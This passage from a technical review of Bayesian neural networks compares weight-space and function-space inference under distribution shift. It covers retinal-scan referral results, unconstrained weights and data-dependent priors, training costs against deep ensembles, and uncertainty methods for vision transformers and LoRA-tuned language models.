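| Single ordinary network | 87.4 | 91.1 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 80.1 | 55.4 |
| MFVI | 83.3 | 85.5 | 88.2 | 91.4 | 93.8 | 93.0 |
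| Dropout | 91.4 | 95.3 | 97.4 | 94.0 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| FSVI | 88.5 | 91.0 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 90.6 | 77.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3 | 91.7 | 95.0 | 94.2 | 91.2 | 67.4 |
| Ensemble of MFVI networks | 85.4 | 86.3 | 89.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Ensemble of FSVI networks | 90.3 | 92.1 | 95.2 | 94.6 | 90.7 | 74.1 |

On the American scans, every method improves with referral, and dropout is the best single-network method throughout. On the Indian scans, most methods get worse as more scans are referred. For the 30% of scans with its most confident predictions, the ordinary network has an AUROC of 55.4, close to chance, but an accuracy of 85.4%. This can happen if most of the retained scans belong to one class and the few from the other class get very confident wrong scores.

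On the shifted data, the Indian scans, MFVI beat FSVI by 3 points at a 50% referral rate and by 16 points at 70%, and FSVI beat dropout at both rates. These results contradict Rudner and colleagues' own conclusion that only dropout outperformed FSVI. FSVI's standard error at 70% is 4.6 points, so noise is unlikely to explain the larger gap. Without referral, FSVI, dropout and the deep ensemble perform about equally well.

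MFVI was the weakest method in the table on American scans but the most dependable single network on Indian ones. A hospital that chose its method by performance on American scans would have rejected MFVI. This is a realistic risk, because the settings of all the methods were tuned on American scans.

### Closer to the posterior, worse on corrupted images

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether more accurate inference would help by sampling the posterior of a ResNet-20 with HMC. On clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the BNN beat an ensemble of 50 networks in both accuracy and log-likelihood. On corrupted CIFAR-10 it was the worst of the five methods they compared, and at high corruption intensities even a single ordinary network did better. MFVI, a much cruder approximation, also did better. The most striking case was heavy pixelation, where the BNN's accuracy was 44% and the ordinary network's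 was 69%, although the BNN had been more than five points ahead on clean images.

HMC is a less certain reference on shifted data than on clean data. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) scored each of the three HMC chains from that study separately and found that their accuracy differed by up to 8% on certain corruptions. One chain was less robust than the other two on every corruption tested. The chains had evidently not all reached the same distribution of predictions. These differences are still much smaller than the gap on pixelated images.

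Seligmann and colleagues compared the same HMC samples with methods that need less compute. On clean and corrupted CIFAR-10, they measured the total variation between each method's predictions and HMC's, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in predicted probability. Under corruption, dropout, SWAG and a better-optimised form of MFVI were all closer to HMC than a deep ensemble was. Being closer is no advantage here, because HMC does badly on the corrupted images. A function-space method that approximated the posterior better could lose accuracy under shift for the same reason.

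### Weights that the data never constrain

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced the failure to directions in weight space that the training data leave free. Their simplest example is a dead pixel. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are black, with the value zero, in every training image. The first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the fit. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior splits into two factors:

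$$p(w \mid D) = p(w_{\text{rest}} \mid D)\; p(w_{\text{dead}}).$$

The second factor is the prior, so each posterior sample has a random value for the dead weight. Ordinary training with a weight penalty drives that weight to zero, because only the penalty affects it.

The difference has no effect until the corner pixels become nonzero. Suppose a ReLU neuron has the value 1 on a clean image, and noise then sets 100 dead pixels to 1. The ordinary network has zero weights on those pixels, so the neuron keeps its value of 1. In the BNN, with a prior variance of 1, they add a random number with a standard deviation of 10. The neuron is then zero in 46% of the posterior samples and averages 4.5 over all samples. The later layers receive inputs unlike any in training, and averaging the predictions does not correct the resulting errors.

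Dead pixels are a special case of a linear dependence. If some weighted sum of the pixels is constant over the training images, the data don't constrain the matching combination of first-layer weights. Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST by splitting the images into principal components, the directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Along the directions with almost no variation, the BNN's sampled weights followed the prior nearly exactly, and the ordinary network's weights were close to zero. Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation hurt the BNN but barely affected the ordinary network. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.

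Convolutional layers share their weights across the image, so a dead corner pixel does not affect them in the same way, but dependencies within the small patches that each filter covers do. As this would predict, BNNs performed well when digits were moved sideways, which leaves the patches much as they were, but badly under noise, which breaks the dependencies in every patch. The same small convolutional BNNs, trained on handwritten digits and tested on house numbers, scored almost 20 points below both an ordinary network and an ensemble.

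A small training set should cause the same problem, because it leaves more directions unconstrained. With 50 training digits, a fully connected BNN reached 53.4% accuracy and an ordinary network reached 66.4%. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%.

### Why mean-field inference partly escapes

MFVI avoids much of this problem because its approximation is inaccurate. Suppose two pixels always have the same value in training, so the data constrain the sum of their weights, $w_1 + w_2$, but not the difference. Suppose also that each weight has a prior variance of 1 and that the data fix the sum with a precision (inverse variance) of 99. In the exact posterior, the difference keeps its prior variance of 2. Independent Gaussians give the sum and the difference the same variance, so MFVI shrinks the variance of each weight to 0.01 and that of the difference to 0.02. If a corruption then lights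 up only the first pixel, that pixel is multiplied by a weight with a variance of about 0.5 under the exact posterior and 0.01 under MFVI.

A dead pixel gives no such protection, because its weight is independent of the others and MFVI can match the prior exactly. The results of Izmailov and colleagues for a fully connected network on MNIST fit this account. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

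| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Brightness | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ordinary network | 98.5 | 70.6 | 86.7 | 50.6 | 34.1 |
| MFVI | 97.9 | 62.5 | 82.2 | 68.9 | 47.7 |
| HMC | 98.2 | 43.2 | 82.1 | 22.3 | 34.8 |

MFVI fell between the ordinary network and HMC under noise and beat both under brightness and stripes. Part of MFVI's robustness under shift therefore comes from an error that a closer approximation would remove. This may be why it lost the least accuracy on the corrupted photographs in the FSVI experiments, though those experiments did not test this explanation.

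Deep ensembles are safe for a simpler reason. Each member is an ordinary network whose training pushes its unconstrained weights towards zero, and averaging the members does not undo this.

### Priors that follow the data

If the prior fills the gap left by the data, one remedy is to choose a prior that does no harm there. Izmailov and colleagues propose a Gaussian on the first-layer weights that copies the covariance $\Sigma$ of the training inputs:

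$$p(w^{1}) = \mathcal{N}(0,\; \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I).$$

If the training inputs never vary along some direction, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing there and the prior variance is the tiny constant $\epsilon$, so the weights in that direction stay near zero in every sample, as they do after ordinary training. The prior depends on the training inputs but not on their labels.

With this prior, called EmpCov, BNNs became competitive with deep ensembles on many of the shifts and matched them in log-likelihood and calibration on corrupted CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%. It barely changed accuracy under brightness and fog, which add roughly the same amount to every pixel. A filter passes on such a shift in proportion to the sum of its weights, and EmpCov does not keep that sum small. A second prior that keeps the sum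 near zero recovered most of the accuracy lost to brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

Each prior protects against a particular change in the inputs. In a test where ten added pixels revealed the class during training but were missing at test time, the EmpCov prior lowered the accuracy of a fully connected BNN from 90.8% to 87.0%, because those pixels were among the main sources of variation in the images. On low-contrast photographs, the BNN with EmpCov still performed worse than an ordinary network.

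Simpler changes helped less. Heavy-tailed priors did not close the gap. Cold posteriors, which sharpen the posterior by raising it to a power, improved accuracy under some kinds of noise but did not help much on average.

### What a prior over functions could change

Exact inference gives the same predictions in weight space and function space, so any improvement under data shift has to come from a different prior. Izmailov and colleagues point out that in models that are linear in their weights, including GPs, the average prediction equals the MAP prediction. Weight directions that the data don't constrain therefore add uncertainty without changing the mean prediction.

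One example is a GP with the squared-exponential kernel $\exp(-\|x - x'\|^2/2)$, where all the training images lie in a flat subspace and a test image is corrupted by a vector $v$ at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the corruption adds $\|v\|^2$ to the squared distance to every training image, which multiplies every kernel value by $e^{-\|v\|^2/2}$. If the GP is fitted by regression to class scores, its predicted scores are multiplied by the same factor. For a corruption of length 1 the factor is 0.61, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.55 and 0.06. With a single training point and noise variance 0.1, adding this corruption to that point raises the predictive variance from 0.09 to 0.67. The model still favours the same class but is less certain, as it should be under mild noise.

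Not all real corruptions are at right angles to the data. Blur, for example, moves an image towards other plausible images, so the scores do not shrink in proportion. A finite network with a GP prior also follows the prior only near its context points, so it would behave like the GP on corrupted images only if those points included images with similar corruptions.

The choice of context points also affects how FSVI treats a dead-pixel weight. If they are all training images, the weight affects neither the fit nor the KL term, so training leaves its mean and variance where they started. If they include plain single-shade images, the corner pixels are no longer zero and the KL term acts on the weight, pulling the predictions on such images towards a prior that Rudner and colleagues chose for its high uncertainty. This might make the network uncertain about bright or foggy images it could otherwise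 classify. They report a single accuracy for all corruptions together, so we can't tell whether that happened.

### A prior on the predicted probabilities

Lin, Watson and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification*, put the prior directly on the predicted probabilities. They use the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of class probabilities:

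$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{c=1}^{C} p_c^{\alpha_c - 1}.$$

If every $\alpha_c$ is 1, all lists of probabilities are equally likely. Larger values concentrate the distribution around one list. The sum of the $\alpha_c$ is called the precision.

The method works with any model that gives several predictions for one input, such as dropout or an ensemble. It fits a Dirichlet to the predictions at each context point. The fitted mean is the average prediction, and the precision is much lower when the predictions disagree, even if their average is the same. The objective is the function-space ELBO, with the KL divergence from the fitted Dirichlet to a uniform one as its penalty. In most of the experiments, the context points were the training images.

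Lin and colleagues also apply this to a single ordinary network, with the precision fixed at the number of training examples. The penalty then has a familiar form. They treat the fitted parameters as constants when differentiating, and with one prediction $p$ and a uniform prior the gradient of the KL term reduces to

$$-\nabla \sum_{c=1}^{C} \log p_c .$$

Up to a constant factor, this is the gradient of the outlier exposure loss, applied here to the training images. It pushes every prediction towards equal probabilities for all classes. For a single network, any gain therefore comes from penalizing confidence and involves no posterior. Consistent with this, a single network trained this way performed about as well on corrupted CIFAR-10 as belief matching, an earlier method that predicts the Dirichlet directly.

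On digits rotated by up to 180°, the function-space penalty left the error rate unchanged but improved the log-likelihood, with larger gains at larger rotations. Adding copies of the training digits rotated by 90° and 180° to the context points improved the log-likelihood further and moved the predictions closer to the uniform prior. But the labels of these copies are known, and training on them with their labels would probably have taught the network to classify rotated digits instead of making it less confident about them.

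The photograph experiments tested ResNet-18 on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five levels. On CIFAR-10 the penalty clearly improved the log-likelihood on corrupted images for several kinds of model, often with a small loss on clean ones. On CIFAR-100 it helped only under strong corruption. The KL term grows with the number of classes while the likelihood term does not, so with 100 classes the uniform prior restrains the network too much. Lin and colleagues cut the weight of the KL term to a tenth to compensate.

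They also tested adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss. Function-space and weight-space models both lost their accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, log-likelihood fell only slightly for the function-space models but sharply for the weight-space models. For example, if two predictions are both wrong, the loss is 6.9 for one that gives the correct label a probability of 0.1% and 2.5 for one that gives it 8%. Function-space inference therefore makes successful attacks less damaging to someone who checks the model's confidence, but it doesn't make them rarer. On CIFAR-100, ordinary ensembles did slightly better than the function-space models at every strength of attack.

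### Shifts found in real data

Deployed systems meet new places, people and equipment more often than artificial corruptions. Seligmann and colleagues used six tasks from WILDS, a collection of data sets with shifts of this kind. The tasks include identifying animals in photographs from new camera locations, judging land use from satellite images of later years, and rating product reviews written by new customers. The comparison leaves out function-space methods, so it shows how well weight-space methods perform but not which group is better.

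Ensembles generalised best on the image tasks, and ensembles of single-mode approximations were usually better calibrated than plain deep ensembles. However, ensembles of SWAG networks were more overconfident than a deep ensemble on image classification. Ensembling also tended to make networks that were already well calibrated underconfident, as it may have done with FSVI on FashionMNIST. Pushing the members apart in weight space improved calibration when predicting wealth from satellite images, but on the image classification tasks the resulting ensembles performed much like a single ordinary network, probably because the members were driven away from a good pretrained starting point.

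A seventh data set, of tissue images from different hospitals, was a poor test because much of the loss of accuracy came from batch normalisation, a layer that rescales a network's internal signals with statistics from training. That loss would have occurred with any inference method. An apparent gain in robustness can therefore come from a detail of the network's architecture.

The usual ranking reversed on the two text tasks, which used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. Ensembles did no better than single networks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the ensemble members all started from the same pretrained weights and converged to the same mode. The most accurate methods were variational, including Bayes by Backprop applied only to the last layer, but on product reviews these methods were more overconfident than an ordinary network.

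## What does it cost, and does it scale to large pretrained models?

Training a ResNet-18 with FSVI takes about as long as training nine ordinary networks, so the usual five-member deep ensemble takes less time to train than one FSVI network. Methods that need less compute keep only part of function-space inference. Some penalise one network's outputs at context points, and others confine the uncertainty to the last layer or its output. Both kinds work on pretrained image models of moderate size. The evidence for language models is thin, because nearly all the recent Bayesian work on them is done in weight space.

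### Where the computation goes

A deep ensemble of $K$ networks requires $K$ training runs, $K$ times the storage of a single network and $K$ forward passes per prediction. MFVI and FSVI double the storage because they keep a mean and a standard deviation for every weight, and at prediction time they run one forward pass for each weight sample. Each FSVI training step also runs the context images through both the fitted network and the prior's network, then inverts a covariance matrix.

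A GP prior also requires inverting a matrix with one row for each context point. This takes little computation at the sizes in use. For 500 points, it takes roughly 100 million operations, fewer than a ResNet-18 needs to classify one CIFAR-10 image.

The Jacobian is a much bigger obstacle. GFSVI needs the Jacobian with respect to all the weights. With 25 context images, ten classes and the 11 million weights of a ResNet-18, it has 2.75 billion entries, which take up 11 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. FSVI needs the Jacobian only for the last layer. Memory may be why Cinquin and Bamler used only a small convolutional network for their image tests. fBNN needs no explicit Jacobian, but it has to run several sampled networks on all the context points in every step.

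Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, give approximate training times for ResNet-18. Their own method, function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB), trains a single network with a penalty at context points:

| Method | One gradient step, CIFAR-10 (ms) | One pass over CIFAR-10 (s) | One pass over FashionMNIST (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 55 | 21 | 18 |
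| FS-EB | 137 | 61 | 60 |
| FSVI | 389 | 189 | 144 |

FSVI takes seven times as long as ordinary training per step and eight to nine times as long per pass. Another implementation might narrow the gap.

### One FSVI network against five ordinary ones

At these speeds, a training run of 200 passes over CIFAR-10 would give the following comparison:

| | One FSVI network | Five ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
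| Training time | 10.5 hours | 5.8 hours |
| Numbers to store | 22 million | 55 million |
| Forward passes per prediction | 5, for five weight draws | 5 |

The ensemble takes 44% less training time and the same prediction time, but needs more storage. Its members can train on separate machines without communicating. The full 10.5 hours would be enough to train an ensemble of nine ordinary networks.

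One FSVI network takes about as long to train as nine ordinary networks. The deep ensemble that beat a single FSVI network in accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 therefore needed no more training time, unless it had more than nine members. Training time also makes the ensemble of FSVI networks look less attractive. It would take more than 52 hours to train five FSVI networks, about as long as 45 ordinary networks, to raise the AUROC from the deep ensemble's 98.0% to 99.2%.

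FSVI is easier to justify when storage is scarce. Using a single weight draw also reduces prediction to one forward pass, but then we can't measure how much the sampled networks disagree.

### Uncertainty on the output alone

Wei and Khardon (2023), in *Variational Inference on the Final-Layer Output of Neural Networks*, remove the distribution over weights altogether. Their method, VIFO, uses an ordinary network with two last layers. One gives a mean for each class score and the other a variance. The training objective is an ELBO with a prior on the scores:

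$$\sum_{(x,y) \in D} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) \Big\}, \qquad q(z \mid x) = \mathcal{N}\big(\mu(x), \mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2(x))\big).$$

Here $z$ is the list of class scores and $\eta$ is the weight on the KL term. An optional term applies the same penalty at random inputs from a box around the data, much as fBNN does.

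With $P$ weights and $M$ samples, weight-space inference needs $M$ full passes through the network, so its work grows as $PM$. VIFO runs the network once and samples only the scores, so its work grows as $P + M$. One pass over CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older image network, took 8.5 seconds with MFVI, 2.2 with VIFO and 2.0 with an ordinary network. Prediction speeds up in the same way.

VIFO is faster but less flexible. Wei and Khardon prove that a single network may be unable to reproduce the average output of an MFVI network at every input. VIFO's variance also does not shrink as data accumulate, as epistemic uncertainty should. The objective has a separate fit and penalty for each example, so repeating every example ten times would not change the best solution. For a single output with prior variance 1, noise variance 0.1 and $\eta = 1$, VIFO's best variance at a training input is 0.09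 whether that input appears once or ten times, but the exact posterior variance would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

Most of the quality came from ensembling. On CIFAR-10, going from one VIFO network to five cut the log loss from 0.527 to 0.345 in one version and from 0.626 to 0.324 in another. Five VIFO networks take 10.9 seconds per pass, slightly more than five ordinary ones. When trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, a similar collection of photographs, or the reverse, these ensembles had the lowest ECE. Wei and Khardon found that no method was consistently best at detecting house numbers. VIFO therefore makes sense as a small addition to a deep ensemble.

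### A penalty instead of a posterior

FS-EB also trains one network and makes one pass per prediction. Its penalty is

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2} \sum_{c=1}^{C} f_c(X)^\top K^{-1} f_c(X) + \frac{\tau_w}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad K = h(X)\,h(X)^\top + I,$$

where $f_c(X)$ holds the scores for class $c$ at the context points and $h(X)$ holds the features that a fixed reference network computes there. The numbers $\tau_f$ and $\tau_w$ set the strength of the two parts. The second part is the usual weight penalty. The first has the same form as the penalty in FSP-Laplace, with a kernel built from the reference network's features. It pulls all the scores towards zero, which means equal probability for every class, and favours similar scores for images with similar features.

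The formal derivation treats this penalty as a prior over weights, which comes from an imaginary data set where every context point has the label zero. The variational version then fixes the variance of every weight at a negligible value, such as $10^{-20}$, so in practice it is a single network. Its uncertainty comes from spread-out probabilities, as in outlier exposure, rather than from disagreement between sampled networks.

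With CIFAR-100 images as context points, FS-EB reached 95.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an ECE of 0.021, compared with 92.9% and 0.040 for function-space variational inference (FSVI). The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 99.4% for FS-EB, 99.0% for FSVI and 93.0% for an ordinary network without context images. FS-EB, which trains one network with a penalty, therefore improved detection about as much as FSVI in roughly a third of the training time. This is strong evidence that the gain from real context images does not depend on having a posterior.

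The context images do not have to come from another data set. With blurred, cropped or otherwise altered training images, the AUROC was 99.9%, but with unaltered training images it was 92.1%, slightly below the ordinary network's. Using fewer context images per step would also save time. Reducing the number from 128 to 32 did not worsen detection on CIFAR-10 and lowered the AUROC on FashionMNIST by one point.

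FS-EB gained less from ensembling than ordinary training did. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ensemble reached 96.0% accuracy and an FS-EB ensemble reached 95.8%, although the FS-EB ensemble had the higher detection score. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues suspect that the stronger prior makes the ensemble members more alike.

### Starting from a pretrained image network

The comparison with deep ensembles changes when the network is pretrained. Ensemble members that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end up alike, and pretraining each member separately repeats the step that takes the most compute.

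FS-EB can use the pretrained network as its reference for $h$. On a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on CIFAR-10, it left accuracy at 96.2% but lowered ECE from 0.032 to 0.013 and raised the AUROC from 96.3% to 98.9%. The gain in detection is smaller than without pretraining, because the ordinary pretrained network was already better at it. With a pretrained ResNet-50, FS-EB improved calibration on three practical tasks:

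| Task | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, FS-EB (%) | ECE, ordinary | ECE, FS-EB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye disease in retina scans | 83.7 | 83.2 | 0.128 | 0.113 |
| Melanoma in skin photographs | 98.2 | 98.6 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 86.5 | 86.5 | 0.109 | 0.090 |

The improvements are modest, and the scores have no error bars. Both networks are still poorly calibrated on two of the tasks, with an ECE near 0.1, and temperature scaling might help as much.

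Repulsive heads on a frozen network add even less work. Steger and colleagues need $(dK + K)n$ trainable parameters for $n$ heads, $K$ classes and $d$ features. For ten heads on a Wide ResNet-28-10 with ten classes, that is 64,100 parameters on top of about 36 million frozen ones. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* includes measurements of prediction time on a small ARM processor, the Cortex-A76. The thesis reports these times for a batch of 128 digit images with LeNet-5, and for 1,000 inputs with a tiny regression network:

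| Network | Single (ms) | Ten repulsive heads (ms) | Ten-member ensemble (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.55 | 2.96 | 25.49 |
| Two hidden layers of 50 neurons | 0.46 | 1.22 | 4.58 |

Ten heads add less than 3% to LeNet-5's arithmetic but triple the tiny network's, so the saving grows with the size of the shared part. However, the heads can use only the information that the frozen layers preserve. If those layers map a house number and a truck to the same features, each head gives both images the same scores, and repulsion between heads cannot separate the images. Steger and colleagues note that residual connections and varied training images reduce this risk.

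### Laplace methods without large matrices

FSP-Laplace, the Laplace approximation with a GP prior, trains one network and needs only its outputs at the context points. After training, the covariance matrix of the weights would be far too large to store for a ResNet-18, so Cinquin and colleagues never build it. They approximate the inverse of the prior's kernel matrix using only matrix-vector products, then use automatic differentiation to map the result into weight space. This leaves $r$ important directions, stored as a $P \times r$ matrix.

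With $r = 100$ directions, the table for a ResNet-18 would take about 4.4 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card, and the method would need 100 derivative passes over the training set, one per direction. The algorithm could therefore handle networks of this size, but the main image experiments used a small convolutional network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. On FashionMNIST with noise images as context points, the method's detection accuracy was 0.797, about the same as the ordinary Laplace approximation's 0.801. With KMNIST images as context points instead, it rose to 0.994, so the context images made far more difference than the GP prior did.

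For very small networks, a posterior over functions takes almost no computation. *NestyNet. II. Coherent Function-Space Posteriors from Scientific Neural Surrogates* (Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues, 2026) fitted an 800-parameter network to simulated stars in a galactic disk. Four directions of variation captured 99% of the uncertainty in the vertical force, and running the physical calculations on 4,000 sampled functions took 0.8 seconds.

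### Vision transformers

Weight-space inference has been difficult in transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models. In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) found that it worked poorly with every approximation they tried. They suspected that a sensible prior over a transformer's weights is hard to find because the relationship between the weights and the function they produce is so complex. They instead put distributions on the attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences the others. *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention* (2026) similarly builds Gaussian processes into the attention layers, with variational inference over the random frequencies that define their kernel. Both methods put distributions inside the network, so neither directly specifies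 a prior over the function that the whole network computes.

Weight-space methods have since improved. *Large-scale Score-based Variational Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (Kim, 2026) replaces the ELBO with an objective that matches the gradient of the log-posterior, and reports good results on vision transformers. *VIKING* uses an idea from function space. It divides the weight directions into those that change the function on the training data and those that change it only elsewhere, and fits the uncertainty of each group separately.

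CLIP and similar models classify an image by comparing its vector with the vectors of written labels. For these models, *Post-hoc Probabilistic Vision-Language Models* (2024) approximates the posterior over the last layers and uses a formula to turn it into a distribution over the similarity scores, without further training. The method improved results on classification without task-specific training, and also when its uncertainty guided the choice of examples for fine-tuning. This is again inference over a few weights, but it gives a large pretrained model a measure of uncertainty with little computation.

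### Language models and low-rank adapters

Bayesian methods for language models are better suited to fine-tuning than to pretraining. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) argues that their benefit in pretraining is unclear, because the data sets are enormous and the pretrained models already seem fairly well calibrated. Fine-tuning uses far less data and often leaves models overconfident.

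Most of this work uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix and trains a small correction, the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. With a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8, $A$ has 32,768 entries, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. But if all of $A$ is treated as random, the number of random entries still grows in proportion to the width. *C-LoRA* (2025) inserts an 8-by-8 matrix between $B$ and $A$ and makes only its 64 entries random. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a very small random subspace was enough to improve calibration. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) randomly switches off some of the rank components and averages the resulting predictions.

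Prediction adds more compute than training does. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) trains several adapters, which saves training time and storage, but each adapter still needs its own pass through the full model. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) models uncertainty only in the last layer, so one pass through the model is enough for any number of samples. This method had better accuracy and calibration than existing methods across six benchmarks on LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, which are openly available and small by current standards.

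All these LoRA methods do inference in weight space, although the redundancy argument for function space also applies to adapters. For any invertible matrix $R$, the pairs $(B, A)$ and $(BR, R^{-1}A)$ give the same correction $BA$ and hence the same function.

*Fine-Tuning with Uncertainty-Aware Priors Makes Vision and Language Foundation Models More Reliable* (Rudner, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to putting a function-space prior on a language model. Its prior favours weights that make the model uncertain on inputs unlike the training data. This prior improved calibration, selective prediction and detection of unfamiliar inputs on both image and text classification. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) describes a similar prior for hospital data. It keeps most weights near their pretrained values, as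 an ordinary Gaussian prior could, and adds a term that rewards uncertainty at the context points. Despite its similar title, *Functional-level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-tuning on LLMs* (2024) takes a different approach, training a mixture of LoRA adapters so that the model's confidence matches how often its answers are correct.

Text classification avoids the hardest part of the problem, because the model chooses among a few labels. A model that generates text assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary at every position. LLaMA-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so 25 context passages of 100 tokens each would give 80 million output values to compare with the prior. It is also unclear which passages would make good context points, since a language model's training data already cover most kinds of ordinary text.
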